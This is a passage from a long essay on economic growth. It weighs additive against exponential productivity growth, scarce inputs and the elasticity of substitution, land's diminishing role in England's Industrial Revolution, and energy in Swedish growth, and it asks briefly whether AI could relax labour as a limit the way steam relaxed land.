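The ten-year tests are fairly indirect evidence for additive growth. If TFP is growing at 1 percent a year, an exponential forecast has it rising by 10.5 percent over a decade and an additive forecast by 10 percent, a tiny gap compared with ordinary fluctuations. The additive model must be more accurate mainly because its forecasts build in a falling growth rate, while the exponential model's estimate falls only after growth has slowed. This is a real advantage, but other models with slowly falling growth rates would share it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can reject a strongly curved path for TFP, but not every gently curved one.

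Consecutive ten-year forecasts also share nine years, so one bad decade counts against a model many times. Jones and colleagues cut the weight of each result to a quarter, partly because standard methods overstate precision. That probably doesn't remove all the double counting.

*Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the evidence for the additive model is much weaker. It compares how probable the two models make each year's US TFP since 1954, given the year before. With the simplest versions, the data are about 50 times more probable under the additive model. But the percentage growth rate has also become less volatile since the 1950s, and the additive model predicts this automatically, since fluctuations of a constant size are smaller relative to a larger total. Once both models allow for falling volatility, the ratio drops from 50 to 1.56. Someone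 who began with even odds would then give the additive model a probability of only 61 percent.

Jones and colleagues also let volatility change in their models and still find a weight near 100 percent. The two results are not directly comparable because they use different years and forecast horizons. Yearly data may be too noisy to settle the matter. According to a comment under *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, TFP growth has averaged 0.7 percent a year since 1955 with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so a gradual fall of half a point would be hard to detect from one year to the next.

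Korea and Taiwan have had nearly straight-line TFP growth, but this may reflect catch-up, since poorer countries usually slow down as they approach richer ones, whatever is happening at the technological frontier. China's record is ambiguous because growth jumped around 1980. In the euro area and Japan, even the yearly increments shrank. Measured against US TFP in 1947, the euro area's average increment fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's from 0.029 to 0.012. Philippon considers this useful because it separates countries with a true slowdown from those, like the United States, without one. But it also means that constant increments are not a general law. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues make the narrower claim that US TFP growth is "conditionally additive" and describe the international series as consistent with this.

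In a blog post on Philippon's paper, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that output looks more exponential than TFP. He also doubts that TFP means very much, since the line between innovation and investment is partly arbitrary. If new ideas are increasingly built into new machines, growth accounting will attribute their effects to capital, and measured TFP growth will slow even if innovation does not. Schooling raises a similar problem, because the US series is a straight line only if TFP includes the gains from better education. Philippon accepts that growth could be lower still if those gains from the twentieth century cannot be repeated.

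Some evidence does not rely on TFP. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) compares linear and exponential models of output per person in 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013, and its results cast doubt on exponential growth. Together, these studies make a strong case against extrapolating the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s, but a weaker case that productivity growth is specifically linear.

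### What additive growth would mean for living standards

Because firms add machines as TFP rises, output per worker grows faster than TFP. With α = 1/3, it eventually rises in proportion to TFP to the power 1.5. Philippon shows that the ratio of capital to output still approaches a constant in a Solow economy where TFP grows additively, so most of Kaldor's regularities can hold whether TFP growth is additive or exponential, but additive growth doesn't produce a steady growth rate.

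Philippon estimates that US TFP is now about 2.9 times its 1947 level, which implies that output per worker grows by roughly 1.25 percent a year. Under additive growth, that rate would fall to about 0.7 percent a century from now, although the yearly gain in goods and services would be around a third larger than today's. The two models' forecasts differ less over shorter periods. Philippon calculates that between 2020 and 2060, with a constant population, US output would double under exponential TFP growth and rise by 59 percent under additive growth. The margins of error on these two forecasts overlap.

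### Whether straight lines with rising slopes amount to acceleration

A single straight line can't describe productivity over several centuries, because extending it backwards would soon make productivity negative. Philippon therefore divides history into eras, each with its own slope. He has no proper TFP data before 1890, so he uses British output per person raised to the power 2/3, which he admits takes "heroic assumptions". This series is flat until about 1650 and becomes steeper around 1830. In US data, the yearly increment roughly triples around 1930, when factories were adopting electricity on a large scale. The first break is the least certain, because the British figures do not adjust for hours worked and people may have been working longer.

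Turning the slopes into percentages shows what happened to the growth rate in each era.

| Era | Country | TFP growth at the start | TFP growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Growth slowed within every era but accelerated over the whole period, because each new era started at a much higher rate than the last. Even after decades of slowdown, US TFP in 2019 was growing slightly faster than British TFP just after 1830.

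Philippon's own model of the breaks leads to a similar conclusion. Each year there is a small chance, between 0.5 and 1 percent, that a major new technology resets the yearly increase in TFP to some share of its current level. If a break came every 100 years and always set the increase at 1 percent of TFP, TFP would double each century, growing linearly within each century but exponentially over many. In fact, the share rose at each break, from 0.35 to 0.8 to 3.3 percent, so growth was faster than exponential.

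The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (2022) criticises this part of the theory, arguing that a constant yearly chance of a break cannot explain why breaks have become larger and closer together. The theory also does not explain how large a break will be. Another objection is statistical, since adding breaks gives a model more freedom to fit the past. A comment under the same post describes simulations of 133 years of exponential growth, in which two straight lines regularly fit better than the exponential that generated the data. Jones and colleagues address this objection for the United States by giving both models the same number of breaks, and in one test giving the exponential model an extra one, and the additive model still fitted better. For Britain since the thirteenth century, however, *Report likelihood ratios* finds that the exponential model fits far better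 when both models have the same number of breaks, although the calculation may not have found the best version of either model.

For forecasting, the breaks matter more than the shape of growth between them. Philippon's yearly odds imply a 5 to 10 percent chance of a new break in a given decade and a 40 to 63 percent chance in a century. He estimates those odds from only three past breaks, without considering which technologies people are developing. He thinks truly exponential growth in services is almost impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

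## How output follows its scarcest input

On the limiting-factor view, growth changes pace when the supply of the scarcest essential input starts to grow faster or slower, or when people find a substitute for it. Neither Solow's model nor Philippon's theory explains why the pace changes.

### The minimum rule

The idea that the scarcest input limits output comes from the study of crops. In 1828 the German agronomist Carl Sprengel wrote that a plant that needs twelve substances will not grow if one is missing, and will grow poorly if one is in short supply. The chemist Justus von Liebig published the same principle in 1855 and got most of the credit, as van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham recount in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants*. Under Liebig's law of the minimum, adding a nutrient that the soil already has in plenty does not increase the harvest.

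The economic version is Y = min(K/a, L/b), where each unit of output needs a units of capital and b units of labour. If one unit takes 2 machines and 5 workers, an economy with 100 machines and 200 workers has enough machines for 50 units but can make only 40, because it runs out of workers. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who assumed fixed proportions in his tables of what each industry buys from the others. Solow works through this case before more flexible ones and writes that "the first bottleneck to be reached limits the rate of output". He attributed the assumption of fixed proportions to Harrod, although Halsmayer and Hoover (2013) dispute that reading.

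*A strong test of the von Liebig hypothesis* (Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs, 1998) compared the strict rule with the results of 12 experiments on wheat and corn in which researchers had varied water and nitrogen. Eight contradicted the rule and four were compatible with it. But *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response* (Grimm, Paris and Williams) found that the rule explained yields of wheat, corn and cotton better than the smooth curves other researchers had recommended. So the rule can be a useful approximation even where it isn't exactly right.

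One reason the minimum rule fails is that plants adapt. Rubio, Zhu and Lynch (2003), in *A Critical Test of the Two Prevailing Theories of Plant Response*, grew duckweed with different amounts of four nutrients. Of 60 growth curves, 23 fitted the minimum rule, 17 fitted a rival theory in which every resource limits growth at once, and 20 fitted neither. According to the rival theory, a plant that lacks nitrogen grows more root and less leaf, until it is short of carbon as well. Investors adapt similarly when they stop building machines that no workers are free to run. An economy that adapts well may therefore have no single obvious bottleneck.

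The rule can also hold in every small part of a system without holding for the whole. Berck and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when each small part strictly follows the rule, total output can still follow a smooth curve. If some patches of a field lack water and others lack nitrogen, more of either will raise the total harvest. The same is true of an economy with many different firms.

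### The elasticity of substitution

A more general formula allows inputs to replace one another to some extent:

Y = [wX^ρ + (1−w)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

X and Z are the two inputs, w is the weight on X, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of Z rises by 1 percent relative to the price of X, firms use about σ percent more X per unit of Z. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Solow popularized the formula in 1961, but Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, notes that Solow and Swan had both used it in 1956.

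Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, so that output is 1 and each input receives half of all income. The table shows what happens if X rises to 100 while Z stays at 1.

| σ | Output | Ceiling if X keeps rising | Cost share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | None | 9% |
| Infinite | 50.5 | None | 1% |

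When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/X + 0.5/Z). If X rises a hundredfold, from 1 to 100, while Z stays at 1, the terms in the bracket become 0.005 and 0.5, and output almost doubles, from 1 to 1/0.505, or 1.98. Z's cost share is then its term divided by the total, 0.5/0.505, or 99 percent. As X rises further, its term shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2.

Any σ below 1 produces such a ceiling, though it can be very high. At σ = 0.9 it would be 512. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) omits the weights from the formula, so its ceiling equals the scarce input. Output still doubles in the two-input case, because it starts at 0.5 and approaches 1.

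At σ = 1 the formula becomes the production function from the Solow model. Output then has no ceiling, and each doubling of X raises it by the same percentage (here 41 percent). When σ is above 1, neither input is essential. For example, if σ is 2 and Z falls to zero, 100 units of X still produce 25 units of output.

### Why growth converges on the slowest input

In a competitive market, an input's cost share equals the percentage by which output would rise if firms had 1 percent more of that input. Output therefore grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the slower-growing input's share keeps rising, so the average moves towards that input's growth rate.

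Suppose X grows by 10 percent a year and Z by 2 percent, with equal weights and σ = 0.5.

| Year | Cost share of Z | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 68% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 82% | 3.4% |
| 30 | 91% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 98% | 2.2% |

If Z did not grow, output growth would fall to zero. *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011) derives this result for a Solow model with energy as an extra input and σ below 1. If the effective supply of energy is fixed, output eventually stops growing, even if technology keeps making workers more productive. As energy becomes abundant, the model turns into the ordinary Solow model.

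Convergence can be slow enough to escape notice. Nerlove mentions that US capital grew about 3 percent a year faster than the labour force between 1947 and 1960. If labour starts with two-thirds of income and technology doesn't change, 13 years of this gap raise output per worker by 14 percent when σ is 1 and by 12 percent when σ is 0.5. Errors in the data could easily hide that difference. But after a century of the same gap, output per worker would be 2.7 times its starting level when σ is 1 and only 1.5 times when σ is 0.5.

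### What cost shares reveal

In the worked example with σ = 0.5, once X has reached 100, doubling it again raises output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling Z instead would raise it to 3.92. Accordingly, X accounts for 1 percent of costs and Z for 99 percent. When σ is below 1, a rising cost share is therefore a sign that an input is beginning to limit output, and a falling share is a sign that the limit is easing. For example, Stern and Kander report that Swedish spending on energy, including food and firewood, fell from about 90 percent of GDP in 1800 to just above 10 percent in 2000.

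The faster-growing input gains income share if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 and loses it if σ is below 1. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (De La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives this standard result. Interpreting a change in cost shares therefore requires some idea of σ.

A low cost share means only that a little more of the input would add little output at present. The economy may still be unable to do without it. Some inputs, such as clean air, have no price and therefore no cost share, even when they are becoming scarce.

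Labour's share of US income has fallen since 1990. If σ is below 1, the simplest interpretation is that labour has become less of a limit on output. But σ could be above 1, or employers could have gained bargaining power. New technology can also change the shares directly. Jones and Tonetti describe a model by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu in which automation raises capital's share by shifting tasks to machines, while improvements in the machines lower it. Capital's share could therefore stay constant even if both effects were large.

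### A succession of limits

Suppose making cloth requires wool, water power and weavers in fixed proportions. Wool is the scarcest at first. Shepherds can extend their pastures by only 0.2 percent a year, so output takes about 350 years to double. Then a chemist learns to make fibre from a common mineral, and output jumps until every waterwheel is running at full capacity. After that, it grows by 1 percent a year as builders find new sites on rivers, doubling in 70 years. When steam engines remove that limit too, output jumps again and then follows effective labour, which grows by 2 percent a year, so output doubles in 35 years.

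A historian with only the output figures would see growth accelerating. An equation like Roodman's, in which larger economies grow faster, might fit the figures well, even though the size of this economy never affected its growth rate. If all three limits had grown by 2 percent a year, and the jumps had been small, the historian would see steady exponential growth.

Output can look exponential even when it is limited by a series of fixed ceilings. If a new substitute doubles the ceiling every 35 years, and output catches up each time, growth averages 2 percent a year. If the intervals between doublings shrink from 80 years to 40, 20 and 10, average growth rises from 0.9 percent to 1.7, 3.5 and 7.2 percent. In a large economy, different industries would reach their ceilings at different times, which would further smooth the growth of total output.

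The next limiting input could also grow more slowly than the last one. Removing a limit would then cause a jump in output followed by slower growth. Past acceleration is therefore weak evidence of future acceleration unless there is reason to expect the next limiting input to grow quickly.

### How to distinguish it from Solow growth

The limiting-factor view and the Solow model predict the same long-run growth as long as effective labour is the limiting input. Cost shares can't distinguish the two on a balanced growth path, because capital and effective labour grow at the same rate and the shares stay constant whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ) is. Kaldor's regularities are therefore consistent with both.

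The two models make different predictions when inputs grow at different speeds. The table compares a Solow economy, in which σ is 1 and technology improves at a constant rate, with one in which σ is below 1 and the limiting input can change.

| Event | Solow model | Limiting-factor view |
|---|---|---|
| One input lags behind the others for decades | Cost shares stay constant | The lagging input gains cost share |
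| The supply of one input suddenly falls | Its price rises just enough to keep its cost share constant | Its price rises further, so its cost share rises |
| Firms keep adding a plentiful input | Every doubling raises output by the same percentage | Each doubling adds less than the one before |
| People find a substitute for the scarcest input | Output rises, then returns to its old growth rate | Output growth moves to the rate of the next limit |

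Energy provides some evidence on the first two. Stern and Kander argue that the 1970s oil price shocks show that σ between energy and other inputs is clearly below 1 in the short run. The shocks are weak evidence about the long run, since firms need time to replace their equipment. From Swedish data since 1850, Stern and Kander estimate σ at 0.64 to 0.69.

A shift between sectors could also explain the long fall in Sweden's energy share. Suppose the economy had a traditional sector that used a lot of energy and a modern one that used little, each with σ = 1. The overall energy share would then fall as the modern sector grew. Stern and Kander admit that this explanation is "harder to refute", though they point out that the share seems to have kept falling after farmers had largely stopped using working animals. Energy could become a limit again if σ is below 1, but not if growth has moved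 to a modern sector that needs no scarce resource.

Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young that puts σ for capital and labour at around 0.4 to 0.5. Older estimates varied widely. Nerlove lists two for American textile mills, 0.68 and 1.03, which fall on opposite sides of the dividing line at σ = 1 although both come from the same data for 1957.

A deeper problem is that nobody observes technology directly. A rise in labour's share could mean that σ is below 1 and labour is getting scarcer, or that technology has changed in a way that favours labour. Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden proved in 1965 that economists cannot separate these explanations using data on output, inputs and prices from one economy unless they assume something about how technology changes. Researchers usually assume that it improves at steady rates, so their estimates of σ are reliable only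 if that assumption holds.

### Whether the view can be refuted

Someone who believes in limiting factors can explain any growth record after the event by attributing speedups to the removal of a limit and slowdowns to a new one. Some input will always have grown slowly enough to be called the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu make the related complaint that people who predict fixed inputs will hold back growth after AI automation often fail to show convincingly how much growth those inputs would allow.

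This is a good objection to explanations of history that name limits in hindsight, such as the cloth story above, which would fit almost any data. It is weaker against a forecast that specifies the input, its growth rate and σ in advance. Cost shares help with such forecasts because people can measure them at the time. If one input stays fixed while all others grow without limit, output can rise by at most a factor of (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the fixed input's initial cost share.

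| Cost share at the start | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.65 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 260 | 160,000 |

An input that accounts for 60 percent of costs, roughly labour's share today, would hold output to less than eight times its present level in all three cases. For an input with 5 percent of costs, the ceiling depends almost entirely on σ. At σ = 0.8 it is so high that it has little bearing on growth over the next century.

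These figures assume that nobody finds a substitute. The forecaster must specify in advance what would count as one, or they could blame any failed forecast on an unexpected invention. If output then passed the ceiling without such a substitute, the forecast would have been wrong about the input or about σ. The formula can't predict when a substitute will arrive, so on timing the limiting-factor view does no better than Philippon's random breaks. But it can help identify which input inventors are likely to try to replace, since they have the most to gain from replacing one that takes a large and rising share of costs.

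## Land as the limiting factor before and during the Industrial Revolution

Before industrialisation, land was the essential input that people found hardest to increase. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, which keeps most people poor. England's wage and population records go back to the thirteenth century, so economists can check how much land limited growth there and what happened when production depended on it less.

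### The Malthusian mechanism

The Malthusian model combines a production function with a rule for population growth. A simple version of the production function is Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, Z is land, L is the number of workers and A is productivity. Because land is fixed, each additional worker leaves less land per worker and adds less output than the last. Population grows faster when incomes are higher, because people marry earlier and fewer of them die young.

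The table shows what happens when α is 0.5 and there are 100 units of land.

| Situation | Productivity | People | Output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Plague kills half the people | 1 | 50 | 71 | 1.41 |
| Better techniques, same population | 2 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Better techniques, after population adjusts | 2 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

Better techniques double living standards at first. Population then grows to four times its original size, at which point output per person is back where it started. If productivity keeps improving at a steady rate, population eventually grows at that rate divided by α, and output per person stays constant.

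A plague has the opposite effect, because each survivor has more land. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed about a third of the population, and further plagues followed. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) reports that between 1410 and 1510 population was about a third below its trend and real wages were more than 50 percent above their normal level. As population recovered, wages fell again and land rents rose.

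### Separating productivity from population

High wages in the fifteenth century were therefore not a sign of technical progress. To measure progress, *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates how much wages change when only population changes, and attributes the remaining long-run changes in wages to productivity.

Their wage series covers unskilled building workers from 1250 onwards. For population before 1540, they use manorial records and tithing payments that the economic historian Gregory Clark collected. They don't use Clark's finished population series because it depends on assumptions about productivity, which they want to measure.

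Wages also affect population, so a simple correlation would not isolate the effect of population on wages. The Black Death avoids this problem because wages did not cause it. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, wages rose by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in population. Bouscasse and colleagues skip the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at pre-plague levels. Estimating the relationship from the whole period instead gives similar results.

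English wages and population were both almost the same in 1630 as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, a population of the same size would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which required higher productivity or some other change in production.

The full model adds capital. No figures for the capital stock exist before 1760, so Bouscasse and colleagues infer it from rates of return on farmland and on loans secured by property. After 1760 they have direct estimates of both capital and land rents, so they can test whether land was becoming less important. Their estimates of productivity growth per decade depend heavily on whether they allow for that change.

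| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land can become less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version, in which productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. In Clark's own series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence, such as the historian Robert Allen's estimate that farm productivity rose 162 percent between 1500 and 1850.

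The date of 1600 is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59 percent chance that growth started before 1640. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also approximate. World population grew by about 0.6 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which in a Malthusian model implies productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade. The English data cannot rule out that rate, so they do not settle whether growth had been accelerating very slowly for thousands of years.

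### How land became less important

England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and its capital stock also grew rapidly. In the model, landowners receive a share α of output, so rents would have risen as fast as output if α had stayed constant. Because rents rose only modestly, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860, while labour's exponent rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and capital's from 0.23 to 0.35. They attribute the change mainly to coal-fired steam engines, which supplied power without the fields and forests that draught animals and firewood needed.

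When land matters less, population growth lowers wages less. With productivity constant, tripling the population would cut wages by 54 percent on the curve for preindustrial England, but by only 39 percent on the curve for 1860. Wages rose after 1800 even though the population was growing. A model in which land stays as important as before needs productivity growth of 16 percent a decade to explain this, while a model in which α can fall needs only 5 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution came from the falling importance of land.

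This result is consistent with technology mattering as much as historians thought, because the steam engine was itself a new technology. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that a simpler model would count both changes as productivity growth. They find that much of the benefit of the technology that raised growth came from relieving a particular shortage.

Trade could also have kept rents down, since England could import food and cotton grown on other countries' land. The model counts any gains from trade as productivity instead of measuring them separately. If imports explain part of the slow rise in rents, English production's dependence on land in general fell less than its dependence on English land.

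The estimates also suggest that population responded to income more weakly than the usual Malthusian picture implies. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and the lower figure is not clearly different from zero. After a plague, population would have taken 115 to 356 years to recover half its loss. Wages could therefore stay high for centuries, and productivity growth of just 3 percent a decade would eventually have doubled them, even with land as important as it was before 1760. This weakens Davidson's argument that labour was in effect accumulable before about 1880, because although more output probably did lead to more people in England, it did so very slowly.

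Population growth may also explain why English wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was rising. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, adding workers to a fixed amount of land is enough to account for the fall. Friedrich Engels instead blamed capitalists for taking the gains, and economists still cite the episode as a warning about automation.

### From Malthus to Solow

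Hansen and Prescott show how an economy can move from Malthusian stagnation to steady growth without any change in its basic rules. In their model, firms can make the same good in two ways:

- Farms use land: Y = A_M × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × Z^0.3
- Factories do not: Y = A_S × K^0.4 × L^0.6

In the model, people can produce goods on farms or in factories throughout history, and the productivity of farms (A_M) and factories (A_S) grows at constant rates. At first, factories are too unproductive to cover their costs, so everybody works on farms. During this period, population growth offsets any improvement in farming, so wages stay constant.

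A factory becomes profitable when

A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of output in a factory whose productivity is 1. In a Malthusian economy w and r are constant, so this threshold is constant too, and if factories keep improving they must eventually pass it. Hansen and Prescott therefore call the transition inevitable.

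Workers and capital then begin to move into factories. Doubling both inputs doubles factory output, so a growing population no longer pushes wages down. Farming continues, but its share of the economy shrinks towards zero and the economy approaches a Solow balanced growth path. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, factories employ more than 99 percent of labour and capital after three generations of 35 years. The value of land falls relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990.

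Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, apply the model to English data from 1245 to 1845. They choose factory productivity so that the first factories open in 1745, when 12 percent of labour and 31 percent of capital move into them. Both shares pass 95 percent by 1895. They also run the model with farm productivity growing after 1445 instead of falling, as it does in their data. Factories still open in 1745, because by then a larger population has brought wages back down. This experiment is useful partly because the fall is doubtful. The data come from Clark's 2010 series, in which Bouscasse and colleagues found a spurious drop of more than 20 percent around 1550.

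The model explains why sustained growth in living standards could begin without any sudden burst of invention once production escaped the land constraint, but not how fast living standards grow afterwards. That pace depends on how quickly factories, which need no land in the model, improve. Hansen and Prescott chose this rate of improvement so that output per person would eventually grow at about 2 percent a year, as it did after the Second World War. If factories had improved only as fast as farms do in the model, output per person would have ended up growing at about 0.15 percent a year.

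### Labour in the place of land

The economist Anton Korinek said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that the Industrial Revolution moved the economy from relying mainly on land to relying mainly on labour. If AI could ease the limit that labour places on growth, as steam eased the limit set by land, growth might speed up again. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on LessWrong, develops this argument from the results of Bouscasse and colleagues. It compares the software industry since 1970 with English towns and early industry between 1600 and 1800, which grew while land still limited the economy as a whole.

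Investors can expand the supply of engines and computers. Engines during the Industrial Revolution, and computers now, replace inputs that investors cannot expand. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for AI that does people's work, which acts like labour in production but accumulates like capital. Hansen and Prescott's model also suggests why a new method can exist for a long time with little effect on growth, then spread quickly once it becomes cheaper than the old one.

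The comparison is less useful for estimating the size of the acceleration. In Hansen and Prescott's figures, British output per hour hardly grew between 1700 and 1780, then grew by about 1 percent a year from 1780 to 1870. This was a historic change, but growth was far from explosive because effective labour still limited output. How much replacing labour would speed up growth depends on the next limiting factor, and the history of land provides no information about that factor.

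*Explosive growth from substitution* also claims that replacing land would have been enough to cause the growth of the Industrial Revolution, even if productivity had not otherwise improved. This goes further than Bouscasse and colleagues, who find that both mattered. Not every great acceleration involves escaping a scarce input. As the post notes, the arrival of farming raised productivity enormously without making land less important.

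Labour also has far more varied uses than land had. Land mainly supplied food, fibre, fuel and feed for animals, so a new source of power could relieve much of the shortage at once. Human work ranges from surgery to roofing to settling disputes, and no single machine is likely to replace all of it at once. The remaining tasks could become the weak links that Charles Jones describes.

Changes in demand may also work against the replacement of labour. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, and this helped make land less important. But they tend to spend a larger share on services such as health care, which still need many workers. Rising incomes could therefore increase the economy's dependence on human labour in some areas while AI reduces it in others.

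If the parallel held, workers would be in the position of English landowners, whose rents rose modestly after 1760 while their share of output fell by almost half. Edhan and Hellman describe a similar possibility near full automation, where total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. They also point out that workers' savings help pay for automation, so replacing workers too quickly could slow further investment until the income from machines can finance it.

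Labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. This is evidence that AI has not yet replaced labour on the scale that steam replaced land, but it is weak evidence about what comes next. In the simulation by Hansen and colleagues, 88 percent of workers were still on farms in the first 25 years of the transition, so an observer then would have seen little sign of how complete the transition would become.

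A more direct measure would be how much human labour goes into AI itself, including building data centres, making chips and generating electricity. If AI services came to make up most of the economy but still needed many workers, labour would still limit growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that researchers could estimate this labour industry by industry, without predicting what future AI systems will be able to do, but its author knows of no serious attempt.

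## Mechanical power and energy as limiting factors

Before steam engines, land limited power as well as food, because fields and forests supplied nearly all the energy people used in production. Several historians and economists argue that escaping this limit made industrialisation possible. It is much more doubtful that energy still determines how fast economies grow.

### Power before and after steam

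A person can keep up about 75 watts of mechanical power through a working day. One horsepower, as James Watt defined it, is 746 watts, which is more than most horses could sustain. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 lifted about 10 gallons of water 153 feet at each stroke and made 12 strokes a minute, a power of about 5.5 horsepower.

| Source of power | Watts | Equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|
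| Person | 75 | 1 |
| Horse, by Watt's definition | 746 | 10 |
| Newcomen's engine | 4,100 | 55 |

More muscle power required more food or fodder, and plants collect energy very inefficiently. According to VoxEU, photosynthesis captures less than 0.5 percent of the energy in sunlight. Ayres and Warr (2002) estimate in *Accounting for Growth* that horses turn about 4 percent of the energy in their feed into work. At these rates, less than one part in 5,000 of the solar energy reaching a field of fodder became work. Watermills and windmills could be more powerful than a horse, but they needed suitable sites and supplied little of the total mechanical power.

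People had long burned coal for heat, but they had no practical way to turn heat into motion before the steam engine. Early engines pumped water out of mines, which helped miners reach more coal, but they wasted most of their fuel. Stern and Kander cite Robert Allen's explanation that these engines were profitable only in Britain, because coal was cheap and wages were high there. The historian E. A. Wrigley adds that the Netherlands also had suitable institutions for industrialisation, but its investors faced an energy shortage because it lacked Britain's coal.

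However, the economist Jakob Madsen and two colleagues found that, once they controlled for innovation, changes in coal production had no significant effect on British labour productivity growth between 1700 and 1915. Stern and Kander reply that people needed innovations to use more coal, so controlling for innovation may remove part of coal's own effect. The regression also captures only short-run effects.

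### A Solow model with energy

Stern and Kander's version of the Solow model combines two inputs, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between them below 1. One input is a bundle of capital and labour, K^0.25 × (AL)^0.75. The other is effective energy, the quantity of energy multiplied by its quality and by the level of technology for using it. Electricity, for example, counts as higher quality than firewood because buyers pay more for each unit of heat. Energy technology includes better stoves and entirely new machines.

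The model behaves very differently when energy is scarce than when it is abundant. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and σ is two-thirds, close to the Swedish estimates.

| Effective energy | Capital-labour bundle | Output gain from doubling energy | Output gain from doubling the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 71% | 13% |
| 16 | 1 | 13% | 71% |

Technology that makes workers more productive therefore adds little to output when energy is scarce and a great deal when it is abundant.

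Unlike Hansen and Prescott's farming economy, an economy with a fixed supply of effective energy stagnates even if its population never grows. This is an advantage of Stern and Kander's model, because the English population seems to have responded only weakly to income.

### Two centuries of Swedish growth

Stern and Kander simulate the Swedish economy from 1800 to 2000. The table gives average yearly growth rates.

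| Period | Quantity of energy | Effective energy | Labour-augmenting technology | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.5% | 4.1% | −0.6% | 1.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1950–2000 | 1.9% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

They then rerun the simulation without some of these improvements. If energy technology had stayed at its 1800 level, output per person in 1950 would have been only 31 percent of its level in the main simulation. Without improvements in labour-augmenting technology, it would have been 81 percent. After 1950, labour-augmenting technology matters more. Output per person rises 3.6-fold between 1950 and 2000 in the main simulation, 2.8-fold without better energy technology and 1.5-fold without better labour-augmenting technology. Effective energy kept growing quickly, but it had become so abundant that further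 increases raised output less than before.

If the quantity, quality and technology of energy in Sweden had all stayed at their 1800 levels, output per person would have fallen by more than half over the next two centuries. The population roughly quadrupled in that time, so each person would have had much less energy.

The results for the early nineteenth century are the least secure. No capital or labour data exist for Sweden before 1850, so Stern and Kander assume that labour-augmenting technology did not improve until then, and choose the rate of energy innovation that makes the model match output in 1800. Energy's contribution to early growth in the model is therefore partly assumed. The model also implies that labour-augmenting technology got worse between 1850 and 1900, which is hard to believe. A lower σ removes this decline, so the estimates of σ may be somewhat too high.

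In *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden*, Kander and Stern (2013) look more closely at 1850 to 1950, separating traditional energy, such as firewood and animal power, from modern energy, meaning fossil fuels and hydroelectricity. Energy and the technology for using it account for more than a third of growth over the century, although labour-augmenting technology and investment mattered most in the final decades.

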